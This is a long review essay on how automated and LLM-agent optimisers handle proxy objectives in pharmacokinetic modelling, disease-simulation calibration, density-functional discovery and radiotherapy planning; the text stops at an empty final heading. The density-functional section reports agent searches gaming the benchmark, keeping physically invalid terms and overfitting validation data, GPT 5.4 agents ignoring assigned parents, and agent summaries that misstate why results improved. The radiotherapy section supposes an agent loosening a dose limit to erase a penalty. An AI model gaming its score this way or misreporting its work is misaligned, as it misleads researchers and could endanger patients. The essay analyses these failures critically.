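In *A framework for nlmixr2auto* (2026), Huang, Standing and colleagues ran their software on the Lixoft tobramycin data, which PKGPT also used. The software's default objective is the BIC with penalties. Three search methods found the same model as an exhaustive search of the software's options, so they did not get stuck on a model with a worse score. However, Huang and colleagues report no parameter values to compare with the 149 litres.

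New patients are a harder test than simulated ones. In *Double-Blinded External Evaluation of Predictive Performance*, two teams modelled tobramycin in 63 children with cystic fibrosis, one by hand and the other with pyDarwin. The pyDarwin team added a clinically meaningful penalty of 3 points for each percent by which the model's simulated drug exposure differed from the observed exposure. Exposure here is the area under the curve of drug concentration over time, which measures how much drug the body is exposed to in total.

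pyDarwin chose two compartments and the human modellers chose one. The pyDarwin model had an AIC 73 points lower, and it also predicted 1,177 concentrations from 147 other children with less bias and more precision. An automated search that reached a better score had therefore produced a better model, for the same drug that caused trouble for PKGPT. The teams did not run pyDarwin without the exposure penalty, so nobody knows whether the penalty deserves any of the credit.

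### Leaving the trade-off to people

A penalty requires somebody to decide how many points a fault is worth. Li, Sale and colleagues (2026) avoided this by treating fit and complexity as separate objectives in *Multi-objective optimization in population pharmacokinetic model selection and optimization*. They added NSGA-II to pyDarwin, an algorithm that breeds new candidates from the better existing ones and returns a *Pareto front*, a set of models in which none can improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. A person then chooses from the set, because some aspects of a good model, such as biological plausibility, are hard to express fully in numbers (Li, Mazur and colleagues, *Multi-objective Optimization for Population Pharmacokinetic (PopPK) Model Selection Using NSGA-II and pyDarwin*).

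Li and colleagues tried the method on four drugs. For the cancer drug DMAG, the front ran from a model with 5 parameters and an OFV of 9,813 to one with 23 parameters and an OFV of 8,025. They simulated patients with four models from the front and compared the results with the real data. The 5-parameter, one-compartment model missed the high and low concentrations badly, while the three-compartment models came much closer. Clearance ranged only from 8.4 to 9.7 litres per hour across the four models.

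A front can also show which findings hold across models of different complexity. For the antipsychotic clozapine, every model on the front included an effect of sex on clearance, which is more reassuring than finding the effect only in the best-scoring model. Li and colleagues also ran a conventional search with a single score, which added a penalty of 10 points per parameter and 100 for faults such as a failed covariance step. For three of the four drugs, the best-scoring model from that search was also on the front.

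However, fit and the number of parameters are both statistical measures. If a physiologically sound model fits slightly worse than an implausible one with the same number of parameters, it will not be on the Pareto front, so the specialist will not see it. Li and colleagues advise users to review the front for plausibility and to exclude unreasonable options from the search at the start. For example, changing a drug's formulation should not alter how fast the body clears it, so the search should not include that effect. They did not compare a search that followed this advice with one that did not.

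Restricting the options can also exclude good models. In *Evaluation of automatic model development tools pyDarwin and pharmpy* (2026), Stübler, Vasyutin and Maas tested two automated tools on 11 datasets from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. In 6 of the 11 cases, the hand-built model was outside the tools' search space, for instance because it included saturable clearance, where the body's removal of the drug levels off at high concentrations. Although both tools had the same options, they selected the same full structure in only one case. Stübler and colleagues concluded that expert review remains essential, but they did not measure what it would have changed.

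### A clinical rule for a cancer simulation

Health economists face a similar fitting problem when they adjust a simulation of a disease until it reproduces published statistics. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) fitted a simulation of anal cancer in HIV-positive men who have sex with men. Precancerous lesions in the simulation can turn into cancer or disappear. The optimiser had to choose the yearly probability that a lesion disappears for each of the ten five-year age groups from 30 to 79. Its objective was to minimise the sum of the squared differences between simulated and published cancer rates in eight age groups.

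Eight targets generally can't determine ten unknowns, so this is an identifiability problem. Without further rules, the optimisers matched the cancer rates closely, but their probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which a clinician would find hard to believe. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues therefore added a rule that the probability must never rise with age, and compared three optimisers with and without it, ten runs each.

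For Nelder–Mead, a classical method that moves a small cluster of trial points toward lower error, the rule was a hard limit, so any set of probabilities that broke it got an infinite error. The average number of evaluations rose from 486 to 21,917, and almost all of the extra ones were of forbidden sets. An infinite error marks a set as forbidden but doesn't indicate how to fix it. A gradual penalty like the one at AstraZeneca does, but a good fit can outweigh the penalty.

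BAxUS, a modern method, builds a statistical model of the objective from past results and uses it to choose the next trial. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues wrote the rule as nine inequalities, one for each pair of neighbouring age groups, and fitted another statistical model to each. BAxUS then favoured candidates that would probably satisfy all nine. BAxUS used 110 simulations.

The third optimiser was an LLM agent based on Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model. It received a description of the simulation, the past results and the rule in words, and was warned that a guess that broke the rule was invalid even if it lowered the error. It needed only 16 simulations, but a run took four to seven times as long as with BAxUS because the language model was slow.

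Without the rule, the agent's median error was about 27 times lower than that of BAxUS, but with the rule the two were nearly equal. Both errors correspond to a typical miss of about 1 to 2 percent of the published cancer rate per age group, compared with roughly 20 percent for Nelder–Mead. The rule therefore worsened the agent's numerical fit but produced a believable pattern, and the loss of fit was too small to matter in practice.

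Gómez-Guillén and colleagues gave the agent a written rule, but the program that ran the agent also checked every proposal against the nine inequalities and rejected any that failed. Somebody therefore had to code the rule as well as write it. The researchers present the written rule as taking almost no effort, because the analyst only has to add a sentence, but they did not test that sentence without the check. The reported errors include only sets that obeyed the rule, so they do not show how often the agent, or BAxUS, proposed one that broke it.

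The check guarantees that the final probabilities never rise with age, but they could still be wrong. The rule adds no data, so several smooth curves may match the eight cancer rates equally well. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues did not compare their curve with independent measurements of how often lesions disappear.

This arrangement would not transfer directly to PKGPT. In the cancer study the language model chose the parameter values, whereas in PKGPT the language model wrote the equations and NONMEM then estimated the volume of 149 litres. A sentence about tobramycin's usual volume would help only if the language model used it to set a limit for NONMEM or to reject the fit afterwards.

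## An agent search for density functionals in chemistry

The rule that a lesion's chance of disappearing never rises with age rests on clinical judgement. Chemists have stricter rules from physics, some of which a computer can check to several decimal places. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents at ByteDance try to improve a formula for the energy of molecules, both with and without such rules. They also kept a test set out of the search, so readers can tell which errors the rules caught and which they missed.

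### What a density functional is

Chemists compute the energies of molecules to predict, for example, how much heat a reaction will release. An exact calculation has to account for every electron's effect on every other, which takes too much computation for most molecules. Density functional theory instead uses the *electron density*, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. A *density functional* is a formula that computes a single energy from the entire electron density. An exact formula exists in principle, but nobody knows one part of it, the exchange-correlation energy, which reflects how electrons avoid one another. Researchers have proposed more than 200 approximations.

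The search started from ωB97M-V, a human design that Duston and colleagues call the gold standard. At each point in space, this functional takes the known energy of a uniform gas of electrons and multiplies it by a correction factor. For exchange, the factor is

*g* = 0.85 + *c*₁*w* + *c*₂*u*

where *w* describes the electrons' kinetic energy at that point, *u* describes how steeply the density changes there, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants fitted to data. The remaining 0.15 comes from a separate calculation of exact exchange. Two longer factors cover correlation, one for pairs of electrons with the same spin and one for pairs with opposite spin. (Spin is a property of electrons that has two values, called up and down.) The agents could rewrite all three factors, while the rest of the functional stayed fixed.

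The objective was the error on MGCDB84, a database of nearly 5,000 accurate reference values, mostly for reactions. If *E*ᵢ is the computed energy change of reaction *i*, *R*ᵢ the reference value and *a*ᵢ a weight, the weighted error over *N* reactions is

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ *a*ᵢ (*E*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ)² ]

in kilocalories per mole. The weights vary enormously. Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation*, a later search on the same database, list basic weights from 0.1 for difficult thermochemistry to 100 for easy cases of weak attraction between molecules, and 10,000 for pairs of rare-gas atoms. A *J* of 4 therefore doesn't mean a typical miss of 4 kilocalories per mole.

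About 870 of the reactions form the training set, which is used to set the constants in each formula. About 2,970 more form the validation set, which is used to rank the formulas, and about 1,150 form the test set. Only the test set is held out, because the search uses the validation set to select formulas.

### How the agents propose and select

A language model does three jobs in each round of the search. As planner, it reads the record of an earlier functional, the parent, and describes a change in words. As executor, it codes the change. A standard downhill routine fits the new constants to the training set, and the program computes the error on the validation set. As summariser, the model then compares the outcome with the plan and writes a diagnosis later planners can read.

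The score of a candidate is

(3.45 / *J*) × 0.9ⁿ

where *J* is the validation error, 3.45 is an arbitrary target and *n* is the number of broken rules. A higher score is better. The main searches ran for 400 rounds each. Duston and colleagues ran them with two language models, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

### Four rules and the price of breaking them

- *Spin symmetry*: "up" and "down" are only labels, so swapping them must not change the energy. The program swaps them in an oxygen molecule and allows a difference of 0.01 millihartree at any point (a hartree is the atomic unit of energy, about 627.5 kilocalories per mole).
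- *Uniform-gas limit*: physicists know the exchange energy of a uniform electron gas exactly. In such a gas *w* and *u* are both zero, so *g* must equal 0.85. The program checks this at four densities and allows a deviation of 0.5 percent.
- *Coordinate scaling*: evenly squeezing or stretching a molecule's electron density must leave the exchange factor unchanged. The program tries this on water at three scales and allows a total deviation of 0.1 millihartree.
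- *Grid convergence*: a computer adds up the energy over a grid of points, and a finer grid should give nearly the same answer. The program compares two grids for the 18 atoms from hydrogen to argon and allows a difference of 0.015 kilocalories per mole.

Grid convergence is a numerical requirement. The other rules come from physics, but they are a small sample of the constraints physicists know. According to *Balanced and broadly-normed meta-generalized gradient approximation* (2026), the designers of the 2015 functional SCAN built it to satisfy all 17 known exact constraints that a functional of its type can satisfy. A candidate can therefore pass ByteDance's rules and still be physically wrong in other ways.

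Each broken rule multiplies the score by 0.9, so a candidate that breaks one rule outranks a compliant rival only if its error is more than 10 percent lower. Its error must be more than 19 percent lower if it breaks two rules, 27 percent if it breaks three, and about 34 percent if it breaks four.

A good enough fit can outweigh this penalty, as happened with the olaparib model at AstraZeneca. But none of the single steps reported for ByteDance's two best functionals cut the validation error by as much as 10 percent, so in practice the penalty was almost a ban.

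One early candidate shows how the penalty changed the ranking. It added a new ingredient to all three factors and lowered the validation error from 4.40 to 4.34, but the ingredient pushed *g* away from 0.85 in a uniform gas. The penalty raised its error to 4.34 / 0.9, or 4.82. A later planner read the diagnosis and removed the ingredient from the exchange factor only. The raw error rose to 4.54, but the new candidate satisfied every rule, so it avoided the penalty and ranked higher. Its descendants led to the best functional that passes all four tests.

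The penalty depends only on how many rules a candidate breaks, not how badly it breaks them. A candidate that misses the uniform-gas value by 1 percent receives the same penalty as one that misses it by 20 percent, and one that misses it by 0.4 percent receives none. The best functional does deviate from the uniform-gas value, but by less than the tolerance.

### The search without rules

When Duston and colleagues removed the penalty, every top-scoring functional in the search broke at least three of the four rules, and most broke all four. The best, SAFS26-x, exceeded the tolerance by a factor of 350 for spin symmetry, 122 for coordinate scaling, nearly 7 for grid convergence and about 3 for the uniform gas.

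The spin violation came from a single added term. Let ρ↑ and ρ↓ be the densities of up and down electrons at a point. The term was −0.174 × ζ, where

ζ = (ρ↑ − ρ↓) / (ρ↑ + ρ↓)

An oxygen molecule has nine electrons of one spin and seven of the other. If the nine are labelled spin-up, ζ for the molecule as a whole is 2/16, or 0.125, and the term subtracts 0.022 from the correlation factor. Swapping the labels changes ζ to −0.125 and the term then adds 0.022, so the computed energy changes even though the molecule is the same.

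In molecules whose electrons are all paired, ζ is zero and the term vanishes. The fitting routine could therefore use the term to adjust the energies of molecules with unpaired electrons (open-shell molecules) without changing the rest. According to Duston and colleagues, the search kept the term because it lowered the training error on open-shell molecules. It could probably do so because chemistry programs normally call the more numerous spin "up". This makes ζ positive for nearly every open-shell molecule in a database, so a correction that depends on the label looks like one that depends on the chemistry.

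The other violations also have specific causes. SAFS26-x passes its exchange ingredients through a tiny neural network that returns a nonzero value when *w* and *u* are zero, which makes the uniform-gas value wrong. One of the network's inputs measures the density's curvature and changes when the molecule is stretched. The program also estimates this curvature from differences between neighbouring grid points, so a finer grid gives a different answer.

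These shortcuts gave no overall advantage, since the best functional from the searches with rules had a lower error on both the validation and the test set. Duston and colleagues conclude that, without enforcement, exploiting the benchmark consistently prevails over physically meaningful innovation. The evidence that this happens consistently is limited, because they describe the violations in only one unconstrained search.

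### Rules and held-out data catch different faults

| Functional | Source of the design | Rules penalised | Training error | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V (baseline) | Human experts | | 3.32 | 4.02 | 3.64 |
| GAS22 | Earlier search without a language model | | 3.27 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| SAFS26-x | Seed 2.0 | None | 2.91 | 3.95 | 3.49 |
| SAFS26-a | Seed 2.0 | All but grid convergence | 2.76 | 3.65 | 3.41 |
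| SAFS26-b | Seed 2.0 | All four | 2.75 | 3.78 | 3.44 |
| AFS26-a | GPT 5.4 | All but grid convergence | 2.81 | 3.74 | 3.78 |
| AFS26-b | GPT 5.4 | All four | 2.65 | 3.65 | 3.96 |

SAFS26-x broke all four rules and still beat the baseline on the test set, with an error of 3.49 against the baseline's 3.64. AFS26-b came from a search that penalised violations of all four rules. Its validation error was excellent, at 3.65, but its test error of 3.96 was worse than the baseline's.

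Held-out reactions could not reveal SAFS26-x's faults because they resemble the training reactions in the relevant respects. They presumably follow the same convention for labelling spins, and their molecules are not stretched. The rules deliberately change these conditions, which adding more data of the same kind would not do. A chemist who used SAFS26-x with a different grid, or who swapped the spin labels, would encounter the errors that did not appear on the test set.

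A formula can satisfy the rules, with perfect spin symmetry and the right uniform-gas value, and still predict reaction energies badly. AFS26-b had the lowest training error in the table and one of the lowest validation errors. Overfitting can produce this pattern, so the test set is needed to detect it.

The validation and test sets contain different kinds of reactions, so a test error below the validation error is not suspicious. Even the baseline's error is 0.38 lower on the test set. AFS26-b stands out because its error is 0.31 higher on the test set than on the validation set.

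The study's headline measure does not show this. Duston and colleagues follow ωB97M-V's developers in reporting one error over the validation and test sets combined, without the rare-gas pairs. By this measure, SAFS26-a improves on the baseline by 9.1 percent, and even AFS26-b improves by 4.2 percent. But roughly two-thirds of the combined reactions come from the validation set, which the search used to select its winners. On the test set alone, SAFS26-a is about 6 percent better than the baseline and AFS26-b about 9 percent worse.

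SAFS26-a, the headline functional, also fails grid convergence, which its search did not penalise. With the penalty, its validation error would have counted as 4.06, placing it behind SAFS26-b at 3.78. SAFS26-a has 50 fitted constants, compared with 19 in SAFS26-b and 12 in the baseline. Although it improves on the baseline on average, its error is 18 percent higher on difficult cases of weak attraction between two molecules, so a chemist studying these interactions might do better with the baseline.

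### How validation data leak through selection

The fitting routine never used the validation set, but the search could still overfit to it by choosing which changes to keep. Suppose an agent tries 200 changes that don't improve accuracy on molecules in general, and each one randomly raises or lowers the validation error by 0.005. If the search keeps only those that lower the error, it will keep about 100 and record an improvement of 0.5, more than any functional in the table achieved over the baseline.

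*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of false improvement: picking the luckiest of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and designing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same data. Standard statistical corrections can handle the first two, but they assume that the design of the candidates doesn't depend on the evaluation data, which is false when an agent uses earlier scores to design new ones.

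ByteDance's agents exploited repeated selection in an extreme way. They often froze the constants of the current best functional and added a small correction, instead of developing the parent they had been given. One candidate had 65 constants, 61 copied unchanged from its parent and only 4 fitted. Because the new constants started at zero, this was a nearly risk-free way to seek a small gain. The candidate had the lowest validation error in the study, 3.64, but its test error was 4.09, 12 percent higher than the baseline's.

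When Duston and colleagues extended the search that enforced all four rules from 400 to 800 rounds, the validation error continued to fall slightly, but the test error rose substantially. (They give no figures for this run.) Only the number of candidates tried had changed, not the rules or the objective, so this is an example of more optimisation widening the gap between a proxy and its goal.

Part of the gap may also come from how the reactions were split. Each group of similar reactions is entirely in one set, so a change can be a real improvement for the validation reactions and still harm the different reactions in the test set. The table alone can't distinguish this from lucky selection, but the distinction matters little in practice because a chemist wants a functional that works on both sets.

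Reusing a validation set does not always do this much damage. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw only a validation score for each model, and their results on held-out data tracked that score throughout. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation performance was more than 10 percent better than held-out performance at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

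The agents in the eight ordinary tasks had large validation sets, and the held-out data came from the same source. ByteDance's search also returned scores rather than examples, but it had fewer than 3,000 unevenly weighted reactions and a test set with a different mix of chemistry. These differences might explain why it overfitted, although nobody has tested this directly.

Telling the agent less also limits leakage. Bertran and colleagues repeated their searches with feedback of a single bit: whether or not the new model beat the best so far. The agents did as well as before or slightly better. The final model can then depend on the validation set only through the record of yes and no answers, and the number of possible records caps the overfitting. For 50 attempts and 7 improvements there are about 14 million records. If *N* is this number, *n* the size of the validation set and δ the accepted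 risk of error, the validation score and the true performance differ by at most

√[ ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n* ]

With 5,000 examples and an overall risk of 5 percent, shared among the seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues combine yes-or-no feedback with a standard of evidence that rises as the search goes on. They tested the method on a classification task, with 30 runs at each of two evaluation-set sizes. Up to 20.7 percent of the changes that existing methods accepted were not real improvements. Their method accepted no false improvements, and its final systems performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The guarantee requires evaluation examples drawn at random from the cases that matter, so it would not apply directly to ByteDance's grouped reactions.

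Another option is to change the data each round. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), each round used a fresh random batch from small training pools of 66 and 100 examples, and held-out scores rose at every measurement.

### What diversity did

Duston and colleagues attribute the frozen constants to a search that had become too narrow. Their main searches kept four populations, called islands, which developed separately and occasionally exchanged their best members. The program chose the parent at random from the whole population 80 percent of the time and from the top scorers 20 percent of the time. This preserved unusual candidates that were not yet good.

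SAFS26-a came from two such lines. One added new ingredients to the exchange factor and stalled at a validation error of about 4.05. The other wrote the factors as fractions, which at first lowered the error but broke the uniform-gas rule because the denominator could drift. The summariser identified the cause, and about 90 rounds later a descendant reached 3.81 by using fractions for correlation only, with denominators that could not fall below 1. In round 197 a planner combined the exchange factor of one line with the correlation factors of the other and reached 3.65, which no candidate beat in the remaining 200 rounds.

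The agents' summaries were partly wrong about why the functional improved. They attributed some of the improvement to a spin-dependent exchange term, but Duston and colleagues found that the code evaluated exchange separately for each spin, which cancelled the dependence.

To test the value of diversity, the researchers ran a search with a single island and reversed the proportions, so that 80 percent of parents came from the top scorers. This search produced the candidate with 61 frozen constants. It used Seed 2.0, the model that also produced the functionals that generalised best, so a weaker model can't be the explanation. But the researchers changed the number of islands and the choice of parents together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

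Safeguards for diversity were also not enough by themselves. The GPT 5.4 searches had the same islands and the same preference for random parents, but their agents tended to ignore the assigned parent and work from the top performer. Both of their best functionals did worse than the baseline on the test set. The search that deteriorated between rounds 400 and 800 is not described as lacking these safeguards either.

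### How far the results carry

The study appears to rest on a single search for each combination of language model and rules, so ByteDance's comparison between Seed 2.0 and GPT 5.4 could be partly luck, as could the small differences in error between searches with and without rules. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three LLM-driven search methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about planning data transfers, the method that ranked last on average for a single run ranked first when they kept the best of its 40 runs. The violations are harder to attribute to chance, because they recurred across the top candidates and have identifiable causes in the code.

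The test error also depends heavily on a few reactions. The test set originally included eight reactions of pure-carbon molecules with 20 or 24 atoms, which are unlike most of the rest. Duston and colleagues moved two molecules from this group into the validation set to give the search a useful signal. Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani calculated that moving all eight reactions out of the test set lowers the baseline's test error from 4.31 to 3.63, although the other 1,144 reactions stay the same.

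Those eight reactions can change whether a functional appears to have overfitted. In the later search, candidate O396 had a much lower validation error than an earlier one, O159, but a slightly higher test error (3.84 against 3.82), which suggests that the extra selection achieved nothing. With the eight reactions moved, O396 has the lower test error (3.23 against 3.31).

ByteDance's search took another shortcut by computing every energy from the electron densities of ωB97M-V. In normal use, a functional also determines the density, so an error in the formula could distort the density and, through it, the energy. Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani ran the full calculation for O159, which passes all four rules, and its errors changed by at most 0.013. Its advantage over the baseline on the test set remained 11.7 percent. They could not check ByteDance's functionals in the same way because the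 fitted constants are unavailable.

They also externally validated O159 on 36 datasets from a newer database, GSCDB137, most of which have no counterpart in the old one. O159 had an average normalised error of 1.139 and the baseline 1.144, which is no meaningful difference. Most of the gain on held-out reactions from the old database therefore disappeared on broader chemistry.

GAS22 complicates the case for the rules because it slightly violates an exact rule and still predicts well, at least for molecules like those in the test set. It misses the uniform-gas value by 1.4 percent, yet it has the lowest test error of the functionals in the table above, and it also beat O159 on the test set in the later study. On the newer database, its average error was 1.190, which was higher than O159's, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

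Another group avoided leakage by excluding benchmarks from the search. Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*, used an LLM agent to revise r2SCAN, a functional whose designers relied on exact constraints rather than fitting to molecules. They wanted better *band gaps*, the energies that electrons need to move freely through a solid. Their main objective was a theoretical quantity that tends to widen computed band gaps, and a program rejected any candidate that violated its list of constraints.

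The resulting functional, r2SCAN+, reduced the average error from 1.26 to 0.96 electronvolts on the band gaps of 24 solids and from 4.79 to 4.42 kilocalories per mole on 329 molecular energies. But its average error in the spacing of atoms in crystals rose from 28.8 to 74.7 thousandths of an ångström. The agent had followed the rules and had no benchmark scores to overfit, but the objective did not include crystal spacing. A random search with the same objective produced a functional with a similar error, 69 thousandths, so the problem was not specific to the language model. Adhikari and colleagues suggest that future searches should also balance the functional's response to changes in density, which earlier work had linked to crystal spacing.

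## Radiotherapy planning by automated optimisers

Radiotherapy planners assume that their objective, like the one behind r2SCAN+, is incomplete. They have used optimisers for decades, but a doctor must approve each plan before treatment starts and can reject it regardless of its score.

### Inverse planning

Radiotherapy kills tumour cells with beams that also pass through healthy tissue. The dose, measured in gray (Gy), is the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. On a scan of the patient, the doctor outlines the target, which should receive a prescribed dose, and the nearby organs, each of which has a dose limit. *Inverse planning* starts from these goals and works back to the machine's settings. The computer divides the beams into thousands of narrow beamlets and the body into small cubes called voxels. It can calculate the dose that any set of beamlet intensities would deliver to each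 voxel, so an optimiser can search for the intensities that minimise the objective, called the *loss*.

A typical loss is a weighted sum

*L* = Σ *w*ₛ*P*ₛ

where *P*ₛ is the penalty for structure *s* and *w*ₛ is its weight. For a target, the penalty is the average squared difference between the dose and the prescription. For an organ, it is the average squared excess over the limit, so a voxel below the limit adds nothing. The automated planner in *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) uses a loss of this kind, with organ limits that come from a prediction of what is achievable for each patient's anatomy. It adds separate penalties at fixed doses for the spinal cord and the nerves to the arms.

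Suppose a patient with a throat tumour needs 70 Gy. No more than 0.1 cm³ of the spinal cord should receive over 45 Gy, and the average dose to a parotid gland, which makes saliva, should not exceed 26 Gy. Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RadOncGym*, use the same limits for head-and-neck patients. The optimiser has found two plans, and for the parotid the penalty applies to the average dose:

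| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | penalty 1 | penalty 1 |
| Spinal cord | all below 45 Gy: penalty 0 | 1 percent at 55 Gy: 0.01 × 10² = 1 |
| Parotid gland | average 28 Gy: 2² = 4 | average 27 Gy: 1² = 1 |
| Loss with all weights at 1 | 5 | 3 |

Plan B has the lower loss, but a doctor would refuse it because it overdoses 1 percent of the spinal cord. In a cord of 20 cm³, that is 0.2 cm³, and an overdose there can paralyse the patient. Plan A gives the parotid an extra 1 Gy, which only makes a dry mouth slightly more likely. The loss does not reflect this difference because it averages over the cord, although damage at a single point can cut off the nerves below it.

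A higher weight on the cord reverses the ranking. With a weight of *w*, plan A still has a loss of 5 and plan B has 2 + *w*, so plan A has the lower loss once *w* exceeds 3. The same weight may fail for a patient whose tumour lies closer to the cord. Human planners therefore run the optimiser, inspect the result, change the weights and limits, and run it again. *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration using a multimodal TPS-integrated compound AI* (Maniscalco, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each run typically takes 5 to 30 minutes, and that the whole exchange between doctor and planner takes three to seven days.

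Planners also enter dose limits that they do not expect to meet. A squared penalty becomes very weak close to the limit, so a planner who wants 26 Gy may enter 20 Gy. The loss then measures the distance from limits stricter than the planner's actual goals, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of plan quality.

### An LLM agent in the planner's seat

In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the planner's part of this loop to an LLM agent. The agent worked in Eclipse, a commercial planning system. After each run, it received the doses, the loss and the record of earlier attempts, then proposed new limits. It was "zero-shot", meaning it had no example plans to learn from.

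The researchers used 20 head-and-neck patients whom their hospital had already treated, all with a prescription of 70 Gy to the main target. They tried two language models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, with and without guidance on how the optimiser behaves, such as the usual range of each setting and its effect on the dose. They then compared the average doses with those in the plans that doctors had approved:

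| | Approved clinical plans | GPT-4.1 with guidance | GPT-4.1-mini without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dose anywhere (Gy) | 76.2 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Conformity index, main target | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| Highest dose, spinal cord plus 5 mm (Gy) | 44.9 | 44.5 | 49.6 |
| Highest dose, brainstem (Gy) | 22.1 | 24.6 | 28.1 |
| Median dose, left parotid (Gy) | 22.7 | 19.2 | 23.0 |
| Median dose, pharynx (Gy) | 47.5 | 39.9 | 49.4 |

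The conformity index is the volume receiving the full prescribed dose divided by the target volume, so a value near 1 means that little healthy tissue receives the full dose. With guidance, GPT-4.1's plans were as good as or better than the human plans on most measures, but the dose to the brainstem was 2.4 Gy higher.

GPT-4.1-mini without guidance would rank first if only the first two rows were scored. However, its plans had the highest spinal cord dose of the three, at almost 50 Gy, while the doctor's limit in the study's example case was 45 Gy. Yang and colleagues attribute the apparent gains to inadequate protection of the organs.

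In the example case, the agent also had to keep the highest dose to the mandible (the lower jaw) below 70 Gy. It lowered the limit in the optimiser to as little as 58 Gy, but the dose stayed near 70 and the loss rose sharply. Part of that rise came from the lower limit itself, since with the dose at 70 Gy, moving the limit from 65 to 58 raises the squared excess from 25 to 144 even if the plan has not changed. The agent concluded in its log that further sparing "is difficult and may compromise PTV coverage" (the PTV is the target), and it relaxed the limit.

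By the same arithmetic, an agent whose only task was to lower the loss could raise the mandible's limit to 80 Gy, which would bring the mandible's penalty to zero without sparing any bone. Yang and colleagues prevented this by giving the agent the doctor's goals to work towards and showing it the achieved doses, with the loss as only one piece of information.

### Dose criteria as the new score

When an agent can change the loss, researchers need another measure to judge its plans. A common choice is the share of written dose criteria that a plan meets, which Maniscalco and colleagues used to evaluate a platform of seven LLM agents based on GPT-5.2. A neural network first predicts an achievable dose for the patient. This prediction sets the initial limits, which the agents then revise. One agent, the critic, rejects dangerous changes, such as deleting the requirement to cover the target.

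The researchers tested the platform on 60 past patients, 20 each with brain, lung and prostate plans. It ran five iterations per patient without human help. The best of the five plans met 89.8 percent of the criteria on average, compared with 85.2 percent for the clinical plans. The best plan scored higher than the clinical plan for 35 patients, the same for 13 and lower for 12. The researchers scaled each plan to match the clinical plan's target coverage, so undertreating the tumour can explain little of the gain.

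All of the improvement was in plans with fixed beam directions (IMRT), where the platform met 94.1 percent of the criteria against 84.3 percent, with 25 of 30 plans better and none worse. For VMAT, in which the machine rotates around the patient during treatment, the figures were 85.6 and 86.1 percent, not a significant difference. Maniscalco and colleagues suspect the software, because a VMAT optimiser commits early to beam shapes and the agents could not change the objectives during a run. If they are right, the search got stuck and the objective was not at fault.

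Much of the overall lead came from selecting the best of five plans. The average score at the fifth iteration was only 86.0 percent, less than a percentage point above the clinical plans. The selected plans did meet more criteria, since the score follows directly from the calculated dose. But selecting by score does not protect what the score omits, and it omits a lot, including how far a plan exceeds a limit. Each criterion counts only as met or missed, so exceeding the spinal cord's limit by 10 Gy lowers the score no more than exceeding the parotid's by 0.1 Gy.

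Maniscalco and colleagues also acknowledge that the score covers only documented criteria, whereas doctors pass on other wishes in conversation and experienced planners know some unwritten preferences. A plan could therefore meet every criterion and still suit the doctor less well than the clinical plan. The clinical plans are also an uneven benchmark. The researchers cite a study in which 40 planners at one institution produced plans that scored anywhere from 80 to 136, so an automated plan can outscore the clinical plan without outscoring the best human plan.

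The platform's critic may have prevented some bad plans, but the published comparison has no run without it. *FUAS-Agents* (Zhao, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested the removal of a similar checking agent in the neighbouring field of focused ultrasound surgery. Without the agent, the share of treatment plans that experts rated highly for clinical compliance fell from 97.5 to 72.5 percent.

Miao and colleagues used ten criteria to score plans for head-and-neck patients from a public dataset. On 60 patients, the expert reference plans met 73.7 percent of the criteria, while an optimiser with every weight left at 1 met 77.9 percent. The experts probably accepted some misses for reasons the criteria don't record, so a plan that meets more criteria isn't necessarily better in a doctor's judgement. The research software also skips some steps of real planning, which may make the criteria easier to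 meet.

Their LLM agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted 12 weights and raised the figure to 82.0 percent. The agent never had access to the expert dose, so the researchers could use that dose afterwards as a separate check. The average violation of the criteria fell by 0.61 Gy, and two measures of agreement with the expert dose improved by 0.60 and 0.22 Gy, so the plans became more like the experts' as their scores improved. However, only 20.5 percent of the agent's plans met all the criteria that applied, and the largest violation in a plan averaged 6.65 Gy, so a reviewing doctor would still have much to decide.

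For SAAS-BO, a statistical optimiser, optimising harder for the criteria with accurate feedback brought the plans closer to the experts'. When it could run only three full dose calculations per patient, it had to screen other candidates with a fast approximate model. It reduced the average violation by 0.23 Gy, but one measure of agreement with the experts worsened by 0.08 Gy, a change small enough to be chance. With 16 full calculations, the violation fell by 0.65 Gy and the same measure improved by 0.66 Gy.

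The approximate model was itself a proxy, and it became less reliable under optimisation. Its average error was 0.22 Gy on validation patients but 0.36 Gy on the settings the LLM agent sent for a full calculation. Miao and colleagues limited the effect of this error by allowing only fully calculated plans to be selected.

### Requests that no plan can meet

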